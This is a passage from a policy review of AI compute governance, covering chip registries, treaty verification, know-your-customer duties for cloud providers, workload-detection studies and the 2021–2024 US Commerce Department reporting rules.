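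Chips in transit are an even bigger problem. By Epoch AI's estimates, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet in use at the end of 2025. An error of a few per cent in that figure would hide many large clusters, so comparing totals is too imprecise. Officials would have to match individual serial numbers and set a deadline for registering each chip to an owner after it leaves the factory.

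### Designs for international agreements

Later proposals were for agreements between rival states, whose governments could help their companies cheat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably be uncontrollable. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

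To enforce these limits, the treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule goes well beyond registration, because the owner of a larger cluster would have to submit it to inspection as well as report it. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. A single cluster at the limit could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would hardly be practical for a banned one unless its owner linked it with many others.

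A threshold of 16 H100s would soon be too high if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one H100 could do after three years what takes 16 today, and a registry would have to cover single chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason their proposed treaty would also restrict research.

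One reason to register chips is that secret data centres may be hard to detect, while chips come from a small number of suppliers, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Advances in distributed training also let developers train a single model across many sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both data centres and chips, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

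Scher and Thiergart also describe a second kind of registry, which records what the chips do. In this "compute accounting", a data centre logs the jobs on its chips, inspectors verify the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verify 20 million of those, the other 1.6 million are enough for about 2.3 × 10^24 operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. That is less than a quarter of the European Union's threshold for high-impact models but more than twice the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, so verifying 93 per cent of the chip-hours would rule out a run above the EU threshold but not one above the treaty limit.

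The level of detail in such a log depends on how inspectors plan to check it. They could rerun part of a job, which would require the customer's code and data and a computer that both governments trust. Or they could judge the type of work from broad measurements such as power consumption, which would reveal less about the customer but make the inspectors easier to deceive. Scher and Thiergart consider both methods difficult.

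Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations if the others failed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Power sensors can help inspectors estimate the total work a cluster did and compare it with the declared jobs. But inspectors have to know about a cluster before they can attach a sensor to it, so they first need a registry or some other way of finding chips. Baker and colleagues judge that states could use the human layers with little preparation, but that it will probably be possible to evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

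Whether coverage must be nearly complete depends on what a treaty forbids. A ban on the largest training runs can work even if some chips are unaccounted for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines rules on smaller-scale work and concludes that inspectors could have high confidence only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster, because answering requests with a finished model takes relatively few chips. It also describes how a developer could do forbidden research on a secret cluster and then use a large monitored one for training. Inspectors would then have to recognise the product of secret research in an apparently ordinary training run.

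### How close a registry is to working

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 technical measures on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Chip registries are on the second step, "near-term", which means they need engineering but no fundamental research. Analysis of existing trade data to spot suspicious chip flows is already deployable. Registries also score highly for use in treaties, as do meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, but those two measures still need research and development.

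The rating is credible for the database itself, but less informative about whether the entries would be accurate. Ansari notes that one proposed method, which identifies chips by tiny physical differences between them, needs further study. Ansari also based the ratings on a personal reading of the literature, without a formal survey of experts, and did not consider which governments and companies would support a registry, though political agreement may well take longer than the engineering.

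### Objections and replies

Chips already sold are the most serious practical difficulty. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to find, but expected them to matter less as newer chips became faster. Scher and colleagues reply that danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Grunewald and Fist's lowest estimate of smuggling into China in 2024 is 10,000 chips, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). If those chips were all H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^25 operations in about a month, which supports Scher and colleagues' argument. A registry started today would need a search for old chips, for which Scher and colleagues would use intelligence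 agencies, police, electricity data and whistleblowers. They think voluntary registration would not be enough because the American and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding some chips.

An American registry would also leave out chips that Chinese companies make for use in China. This gap matters little for Fist and Grunewald's purpose of checking whether exported American technology has stayed where it should. But a treaty on AI training could not work if one side's hardware went uncounted. Shavit proposes counting chips at every advanced chip factory, including those in China, with the Chinese government's cooperation. That cooperation does not exist, and there may be little time to secure it. Ansari estimates that sometime between about 2032 and 2036, chipmaking could become too widely spread for this kind of leverage. Avellar and Grunewald warn that foreign governments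 and resellers may not cooperate enough to track resales even of exported American chips.

A list of the largest chip owners and their addresses would interest thieves, competitors and, in a war, military planners. Governments could misuse it too, as Ansari points out. A registry could reduce these risks by recording less, since a mail-in check requires a serial number, a contact for the owner and a country, but no street address. Without the address, however, inspectors could not compare the entry with a building's electricity use or visit unannounced. Entries could also be kept confidential, as American export filings already are for commercial and security reasons. An intruder might still alter the registry, for example by marking stolen chips as scrapped. Copies held by several governments would expose such a change, but not false information originally supplied by an owner.

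Cost is a weaker objection. Fist and Grunewald estimate that a pilot would cost under $1 million and a full programme, with capacity for 30,000 inspections a year, about $11 million, mostly for 33 employees. At 5,000 inspections the total is $11.8 million, or about the price of 300 chips at their assumed $40,000 each. The estimate may be too low, because it allows less than ten minutes of staff time per chip and leaves out the reporting work of owners and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald add that the offices would need secure storage and staff trained to spot counterfeits, and suggest starting in a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. But even three times Fist and Grunewald's estimate would be only about 8 per cent of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Capacity may be a harder problem, since BIS carried out only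 about 1,000 end-use checks of all kinds in 2021.

Supporters often compare chip registries with nuclear material accounting, in which states declare their material and IAEA inspectors verify the declarations. The comparison is good in several respects, since both uranium and advanced chips have civilian and military uses, come from a concentrated industry and can be counted or measured. Chips are easier to account for in one way, because each has its own number, while inspectors must weigh and sample nuclear material and accept some measurement error. But chips are harder to detect. Ansari notes that they are not radioactive, so a border guard has no equivalent of a radiation detector.

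A chip registry that depended only on random checks of declared chips would repeat an earlier mistake in nuclear inspections. Before the 1990s the IAEA relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to assess each country as a whole, using many kinds of information.

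### The customers of a registered owner

Even a complete and accurate registry of owners would leave out much of what officials want to know about rented chips. Suppose that Birch, the Singaporean company in the earlier example, registers its 4,000 chips and BIS asks for one that is in Cedar's building in Malaysia. Fist and Grunewald would make the owner responsible for arrangements with whoever has physical access, so Birch gets a technician to remove the chip and a courier takes it to the American office. Birch passes because the serial number matches and nobody has tampered with the chip.

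In the same week, the reseller Dogwood could replace its Brazilian customer with one in Shanghai. Birch would have nothing to report, because no chip had changed owners, moved or broken. BIS would also learn nothing from drawing another 230 serial numbers.

Shavit's logs would give inspectors more information, since a chip would record traces of a training run no matter who rented it. Inspectors would need the full record of the run to interpret those traces. When chips are rented, the customer usually has that record, but the directory names only the owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would address this gap by requiring compute providers to identify their customers.

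## From 2023: what cloud providers can see of their customers

Cloud providers' billing files could supply the customer names that a register of chip owners leaves out, but in 2023 American providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such a duty in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, modelled on the rules that require banks to identify their clients. They published the proposal two months before they wrote to BIS about rented chips.

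The scheme would apply only to customers whose total use of compute, measured in FLOP, passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, so that only a handful of models would qualify. Providers charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at a customer's code. They would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. Anyone who wants thousands of chips also has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, so the staff learn of the project early.

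A provider would record the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registers and ask what the compute was for. It would also investigate, "where relevant", anyone to whom the customer sublet the compute, so Birch would have a reason to ask Dogwood about Elm.

The provider would keep most of this information and tell the government only about customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as companies on the Entity List, companies with unclear funding, or those asking for much more compute than leading models usually need. The government would not receive a list of all large customers.

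Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department with the staff to investigate providers and the willingness to fine them. They cited banking as a warning. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

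In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a larger part for cloud providers, with four roles. As securers, providers would protect their customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would keep track of who rented what. As verifiers, they would check what customers say about themselves and their work, and as enforcers, they would restrict or end access for customers who break the rules.

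Suppose developers must notify the government before a large training run, and a customer claims to have trained several small models instead. The provider would compare this claim with its own measurements. If the two did not match, the provider could ask for an explanation, tell the regulator or suspend the account, depending on what the law allowed.

Some of these roles are more practical than others. Providers already keep extensive records, and they can easily close an account. They cannot block a particular model, because they do not know which one a customer is running. According to Heim and colleagues, their security is usually good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. The records would need protection too, since detailed files on every large AI project would be worth stealing.

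### What the provider can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The providers often already collected technical data on clusters and individual servers, because they use it to improve their services. Together with billing data, it gives them the following view:

| Information | What it can tell the provider | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
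| Account: name, address, payment details, IP addresses, login times | Who signed the contract, and where users connect from | The customer can falsify much of it |
| Chips ordered and hours billed | The most computing the customer can have done | Does not show what the chips did |
| Cluster layout | Which chips are able to work on one job | The chips may be doing separate jobs |
| Network traffic | Which servers are cooperating, and how much data enters or leaves the cluster | Patterns change with model design and software |
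| Power draw | When the chips are busy, and perhaps with what kind of work | Power does not rise in proportion to operations |
| Chip counters, such as core and memory use | How hard the chips are working | Hard to collect if the customer controls all the software |

Several of these signs are more informative together. A customer that orders tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them probably wants to train a large model. During training, the chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange little data with the internet. The load on a cluster that answers users' questions varies more because demand rises and falls, and the cluster has to send every answer out over the internet.

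A cloud provider ordinarily does not see a customer's code, training data or model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). The main barrier is often the contract, in which the provider promises not to look at customers' data without permission except to keep the service running or comply with the law. The names of a reseller's clients are also hidden from the provider, although it may get a hint of how many clients the reseller has from separate groups of busy servers.

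Technical protections further limit what providers can see. Encryption hides the content of stored files and messages, but the provider can still see how much data moves, when, and between which machines. Confidential computing also protects code and data while the chip is processing them. Nvidia's H100 and some Intel and AMD server processors do this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the provider cannot read.

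A customer can also rent whole machines and install all the software itself, an arrangement known as "bare metal". The provider then has no management software on the server and has difficulty reading the chip's counters, but it still runs the network and can measure the server's power use from outside. Large training customers usually have their servers to themselves already, so many of the customers of most interest to a regulator could use this option.

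Confidential computing could help a regulator as well as hinder one. The protected area can issue a signed statement about a job, for example that the customer ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would similarly report the amount of compute used or the layout of a cluster. Such chips would have to resist physical tampering, possibly by governments, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a careless design could leak trade secrets or make surveillance easier. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use, so a registry could not yet rely on them.

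### From chip-hours to operations

Heim and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computing a customer has done. This is less demanding than the verified job log that Scher and Thiergart describe. The simplest version needs only an invoice and the formula for training compute: chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Suppose that Birch's 4,000 chips are H100s and that Dogwood rents all of them for 90 days. The invoice shows 4,000 × 24 × 90 = 8.64 million chip-hours, or 3.11 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At a peak of 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the cluster can have done at most 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The real figure depends on utilisation:

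| Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 6.2 × 10^24 | 62 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 1.2 × 10^25 | 124 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1.9 × 10^25 | 187 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 3.1 × 10^25 | 311 per cent | 31 per cent |

The lower threshold, 10^25 operations, is the European Union's, and the higher, 10^26, was set by an American executive order in 2023. Birch can rule out a run of 10^26 operations from the invoice alone. Even using 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed, the cluster could have performed at most 6.2 × 10^25. But Birch cannot tell from the invoice whether the cluster passed 10^25, because the total could be above or below that threshold within the normal range of utilisation, 20 to 60 per cent.

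The same uncertainty affects the warnings that Egan and Heim proposed. With a threshold of 10^25, Dogwood would reach the 50 per cent warning after 24 days at 60 per cent utilisation, 36 days at 40 per cent and 72 days at 20 per cent. A cautious provider could assume the highest plausible utilisation, but it would then check some customers who never come near the threshold.

Birch could narrow the range by using readings such as how busy the chips' cores were. Heim and colleagues call this an "empirical" estimate, in contrast to the "theoretical" one above. If the readings put average utilisation between 38 and 42 per cent, the total would lie between 1.18 and 1.31 × 10^25.

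Even an exact total is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself, because developers experiment and start again. If one developer had used the whole 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the training run would have taken between 3 and 6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Dogwood has several clients, so any single run could have been smaller still. A total above the threshold is therefore a reason to ask questions, while a total well below it is good evidence that no run above the threshold took place on those chips.

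The number of chips needed also depends on their assumed peak speed. Heim and colleagues say that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, which implies a peak of only 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. At a peak of 10^15, about 38,000 chips would be enough.

### Telling training from other work

Compute accounting measures how much work a cluster does, but not what kind. A provider has to classify the workload to find out whether the cluster is training a model, answering users or simulating the weather. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for large jobs, citing earlier research that classified jobs from an MIT dataset with 95 per cent accuracy. They cautioned that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware, and that real customers' work would vary more.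 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still treated reliable classification as an open question.

Three experiments in 2026 provided better evidence. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and mistook other work for training in 3.06 per cent of cases. It was at least 99 per cent accurate on undisguised work run on a chip model that they had left out of its training data.

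This method would be the easiest for a cloud provider to adopt, since it needs no new equipment and does not slow the customer's work. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, whereas leading developers train on thousands. The method also depends on readings that have not been falsified. A provider can trust the counters on servers it manages, but a bare-metal customer controls the software that reads them. A regulator who suspected the provider itself would need chips whose readings could be verified as genuine.

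In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads from a chip's power draw rather than its own counters. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training, answering users and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not encountered before. Training stands out mainly because the chip regularly stops calculating to update the model's parameters, which briefly reduces its power draw. The operator cannot falsify such a measurement with software. However, an inspector would need access inside the server, and results from a single chip may not carry over to other designs.

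A power meter for a whole building would be much less intrusive. Each step of a large training run takes about a second, during which the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, if the meter took at least two readings a second. In principle, Cedar could install such a meter in its building without access to Birch's servers.

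The simulation only roughly represents a real building. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large cluster, and they chose many of the values for ordinary AI services themselves. They also assumed that one job accounted for 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power, which would seldom be true in a building with many tenants. The meter detects a regular cycle, whatever its cause, so other programs with a similar rhythm also trigger it.

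In all three studies, detection became less reliable when operators deliberately altered the pattern of their work, and it fell to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test. However, these alterations usually made training slower or more expensive. None of the studies measured traffic between servers, which Heim and colleagues list among the distinguishing signs of a large training run.

The classifiers may also need constant updating, since new chips and training methods change the patterns. Ansari raises the deeper problem that the computing patterns of training and use may converge, as developers increasingly improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers. A provider might then find it harder to tell training from use, and a regulator might care less about the difference.

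### The case against using providers as informants

Customers have good reasons to keep their use of compute secret. A rival could tell from chip-hours alone when a developer had started training its next model. Foreign customers may also fear that a government will use the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the United States government used a foreign-intelligence law to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

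They reply that the scheme would apply to a few large companies, while privacy laws such as the European Union's mainly protect individuals. Providers would use data they mostly already have, and might report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is a fair answer to the worry about mass surveillance, but it is less convincing about trade secrets, because the few companies under scrutiny are the ones with the most valuable plans.

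False alarms are a problem even for an accurate classifier, because undeclared training is presumably rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large rentals, of which 20 involve undeclared training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole rentals, the provider would catch nearly all 20 but wrongly flag about 30 of the other 980, so three in five alarms would be false. Those rates come from 30-second samples. A provider can watch a rental for weeks, so it could do better by combining many samples, but this would not help if a legitimate program looked like training all the time. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if every alarm goes to a regulator. They suggest asking customers in advance what they plan to run, and investigating doubtful cases before reporting them.

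Stricter rules in one country could also drive customers to cloud providers abroad, and its government would then lose all visibility of them. Checking customers also costs money. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would affect only a small number of customers and well-funded providers.

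To address the problem of customers leaving, Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They add that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that joined. They concede that this might harm the American chip industry and would work only while those countries led in chipmaking. Some governments might also keep their rules light to attract business. The proposal therefore depends on diplomacy that had hardly begun when they wrote. Until that diplomacy succeeded, a provider like Birch could offer customers a way around the American checks.

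The fourth objection is that cloud providers have conflicts of interest. Among the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips, Google and Meta train leading models of their own, while Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, because the provider profits from the developer's progress. A provider that builds models could also misuse the reporting duty to study its competitors. They suggest outside scrutiny, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and, if necessary, antitrust action to limit the partnerships. All of these require the government to inspect providers, which loses some of the convenience of relying on them. The objection is a stronger argument against treating a provider's report as proof than against collecting reports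 at all, since an inspector can compare them with electricity bills, chip purchases and the developer's own declarations.

### Adding up one customer's use

Suppose Elm rents 1,500 H100s from each of three providers for 90 days, perhaps because none of them has 4,500 to spare. At 40 per cent utilisation, each provider counts 4.7 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half of 10^25, so Elm would not trigger even the first warning, although its total across the three is 1.4 × 10^25.

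No provider can calculate this total, because each has only its own invoices. Confidentiality clauses may prevent providers from comparing records, and American antitrust law may restrict competitors from exchanging information about customers. Providers may also know the same customer by different names if it rents through subsidiaries. Egan and Heim recommended official guidance on what providers could lawfully share, noting that the antitrust authorities had already accepted exchanges about cyber threats. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

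Heim and colleagues thought that developers could seldom evade a well-chosen threshold by splitting work among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold lay just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few providers have enough chips. The argument holds for a model that uses ten times the threshold, but a developer could stay below the threshold with only two providers if the model exceeded it by half.

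Providers could catch some of these cases by recording the rate of computing as well as the total. A developer that moved a training run between providers every few weeks might never reach the threshold at any of them, but each provider would see a cluster running fast enough to reach it in a few months.

A central record would be a more direct way to total a customer's compute across providers. Each provider would send an authority the customer's registration number and owners, the type and number of chips, the chip-hours and the dates. The authority could then add up Elm's three rentals and group subsidiaries under their common owner, without showing any provider its competitors' files.

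Resale could lead the authority to count the same chips twice. If Birch reported 4,000 chips rented to Dogwood and Dogwood reported 1,000 of the same chips rented to Elm, adding the reports would give 5,000 chips instead of 4,000. Resellers would have to state whose chips they were renting out, so that the authority could trace each rental to the last customer and count it once. A customer's total may also cover several unrelated jobs. Elm might be training a model with one provider and serving users with another, and data traffic between the clusters would be one clue to whether they were being used for the same job.

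Such a record would cover only providers required to report. The customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 was for American providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to Birch, a Singaporean company renting out its own chips, or to Dogwood as Birch's reseller.

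## 2023 to 2025: the first United States reporting rules and what became of them

The customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order, published as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2021), describes foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them for an attack and moved to new ones before investigators could obtain the records. Foreign resellers made them even harder to trace. The White House (2021) called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

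Providers were to record each foreign customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email address and telephone number, as well as the IP address, date and time of each login. The order's definition of infrastructure as a service covered everything from free trials to bare-metal servers, so it included rented AI clusters even though the order did not mention AI.

The order gave the department 180 days to propose rules. Eight months after the order, the department had published only a request for comments, and it took another two years to publish draft rules. By then, a second president had told the department to cover AI as well.

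### A cluster "in a single datacenter"

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It had separate provisions for companies that build models or own hardware and for foreigners who rent hardware.

For the first group, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power. These are the basic entries of a data-centre registry, though the requirement covered only very large sites.

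The order's provisional definition of a cluster applied until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. It defined a cluster as "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). Two machines count as transitively connected if a chain of other machines links them.

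The order did not say how many bits each operation should use or whether to assume sparsity, the shortcut that doubles a chip's advertised speed. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold therefore depends on the method of counting:

| Method of counting | Peak speed of one H100, in operations per second | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, no sparsity | 9.89 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
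| 16-bit numbers, with sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit numbers, no sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |

At 16 bits without sparsity, the usual basis for estimates of training compute, the threshold was about 101,000 H100s. The chips alone would draw 71 megawatts. In July 2024, xAI's Memphis cluster became the first to reach 100,000 H100s. It was then about 1 per cent below the threshold on this count, but far above it on the other three.

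The definition covered only machines in a single data centre, which created a larger gap. Suppose a company has 120,000 H100s in one hall. At 16 bits their combined peak is 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, so the company must report them. If it instead puts 60,000 in each of two data centres and joins them with a fast link, each site has a peak of only 5.9 × 10^19. Neither site meets the definition, so the company has nothing to report, even though it may be able to use the chips for the same job. Whether a company had to report could also depend on whether officials counted two halls on one campus as one data centre or two.

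A company could train a very large model on a cluster smaller than this. The order's separate threshold for reporting models was 10^26 operations in total. At 40 per cent utilisation, 101,000 H100s would reach it in about 29 days, and a third as many would take less than three months. A developer using the smaller cluster would have to report the model, but the cluster's owner would not have to report the hardware.

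### January 2024: foreign customers and resellers

Executive Order 14110 relied on the same emergency powers as the 2021 order for its provisions on foreign customers. It directed the Commerce Department to extend identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers and to require reports when foreigners trained large models on American cloud services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined these instructions with those of the 2021 order in a single draft rule.

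The draft required every American provider to have a written customer identification programme. Providers would collect the name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses of all their customers, including Americans, mainly to find out which were foreign. They would then verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. BIS defined beneficial owners much as Egan and Heim had. It dropped the national identification number listed in the 2021 order because commenters had persuaded it that checking the numbers would be too burdensome.

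Providers would keep these customer files, send BIS descriptions of their procedures, and certify each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. Investigators would still have to request an individual customer's records. The draft resembled Egan and Heim's scheme in that respect, but it set no minimum size, so it would have applied to someone renting one small server as well as to a developer with thousands of chips.

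American resellers would have the same duties as other American providers. BIS could not regulate foreign resellers as easily, so it proposed to work through their suppliers. An American provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller had an adequate identification programme, and the provider would have to give BIS a copy of the programme within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that the reseller was not carrying out the programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

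If Birch had been American instead of Singaporean, the rule would have helped officials find Elm. Birch would have had to make sure that Dogwood, its reseller in Dubai, verified Elm's identity. Dogwood would have held the file, and Birch could have lost the right to supply Dogwood if there was no file.

The chain could easily be longer. Suppose Dogwood sold to a second reseller, which then sold to Elm. BIS described a foreign reseller in one passage as a foreigner with an account at an American provider, and in another as a foreigner with any account from which it resold computing. The second reseller would meet only the broader description, so perhaps nobody had a clear duty to keep a record of Elm's identity.

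The draft required a report to the government only for large training runs. An American provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that it knew "results or could result" in a foreigner training a model above the threshold. A foreign reseller would report to its American provider within the same time, and the provider would pass the report on to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. Each report would contain:

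- the customer's name, address, owners, payment details and internet addresses
- the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of AI chip
- the customer's measures for protecting the finished model, and any related security breaches in the past four years.

In BIS's colocation example, a company that trains a model for a foreign client on machines in another company's building must report the training. The owner of the building, like Cedar in Malaysia, does not have to.

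"Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. This mattered because providers ordinarily cannot see their customers' code. A provider that rented 40,000 H100s to a foreign developer for three months could hardly claim not to know that a large training run was possible. The words "could result" might also cover a foreign company that rented that many chips only to answer users' requests. BIS asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a reportable model, but did not propose any.

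Under the provisional threshold, a foreign customer could avoid being reported by training on a smaller cluster for longer. Until BIS set other criteria, Executive Order 14110 covered a customer's model only if it both took more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. A customer with 50,000 H100s would exceed 10^26 operations in about 59 days at 40 per cent utilisation, but its cluster would have only half the speed needed to meet the second condition. BIS had the authority to correct this flaw by publishing new technical conditions.

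### September 2024: quarterly reports from American companies

In September 2024, BIS proposed to turn the other half of the order, on American developers and cluster owners, into a permanent reporting system. It would apply to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States. They would have to notify BIS each quarter if they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquire a large cluster within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which they would have to answer within 30 days. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

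The draft in the Federal Register (2024) changed the definition of a cluster. It removed the reference to a single data centre, excluded sparsity from the calculation of computing capacity and raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Under the draft, two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would count as one cluster if the connection between them was fast enough and qualified as "data center networking". BIS gave no reason for removing the reference to a single data centre. The draft also did not specify how many bits each operation uses, so the threshold could still mean either 101,000 H100s or half that number.

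The system would probably have taken little work to run. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large technology firms, exceeded the thresholds, and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

BIS listed four subjects that its questions had to cover: the development of models, the ownership and protection of their weights, the results of safety tests, and other risks to safety or national security. Executive Order 14110 had also mentioned the location and total computing power of a cluster, but these were not on the list. The list was a minimum, so BIS could still have asked about them, but a later administration could have stopped asking without changing the rule.

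Neither 2024 proposal would have identified every large user. The table below shows what the government would have learned about a cluster of 120,000 H100s belonging to an American cloud provider, assuming that BIS had closed the gap in the threshold for foreign customers:

| What the tenant does | January proposal | September proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer abroad trains a model above 10^26 operations | Provider reports the developer and the run | Provider reports the cluster |
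| American developer trains a model above 10^26 operations | No report on the run | Provider reports the cluster; developer reports the run |
| Foreign company runs a finished model for its users | Provider verifies the company but probably sends no report | Provider reports the cluster |
| American company runs a finished model for its users | Provider keeps basic account details | Provider reports the cluster |

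The two proposals complemented each other for training. For other uses of a cluster, BIS would have known who owned it but not who was renting it. The September proposal might also not have covered American companies' subsidiaries incorporated abroad, because BIS included foreign branches but did not mention these subsidiaries.

### Support and objections

BIS received 21 comments when it first asked for advice in 2021. According to its summary, commenters generally supported identity checks for all prospective customers, and many wanted providers to keep records across a wide range of services. Some opposed any exemptions because they thought these would conflict with the 2021 order's aim of tackling hackers' use of American cloud services.

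Others thought the checks would be useless against skilled hackers, who know how to evade them. This is a serious objection to a rule about small servers, which anyone can rent with a false name and a stolen credit card, but a weaker one for large AI clusters, which a customer can rent only by negotiating a contract. A front company could still sign the contract, so the provider would have to find out who owned the company and where its money came from.

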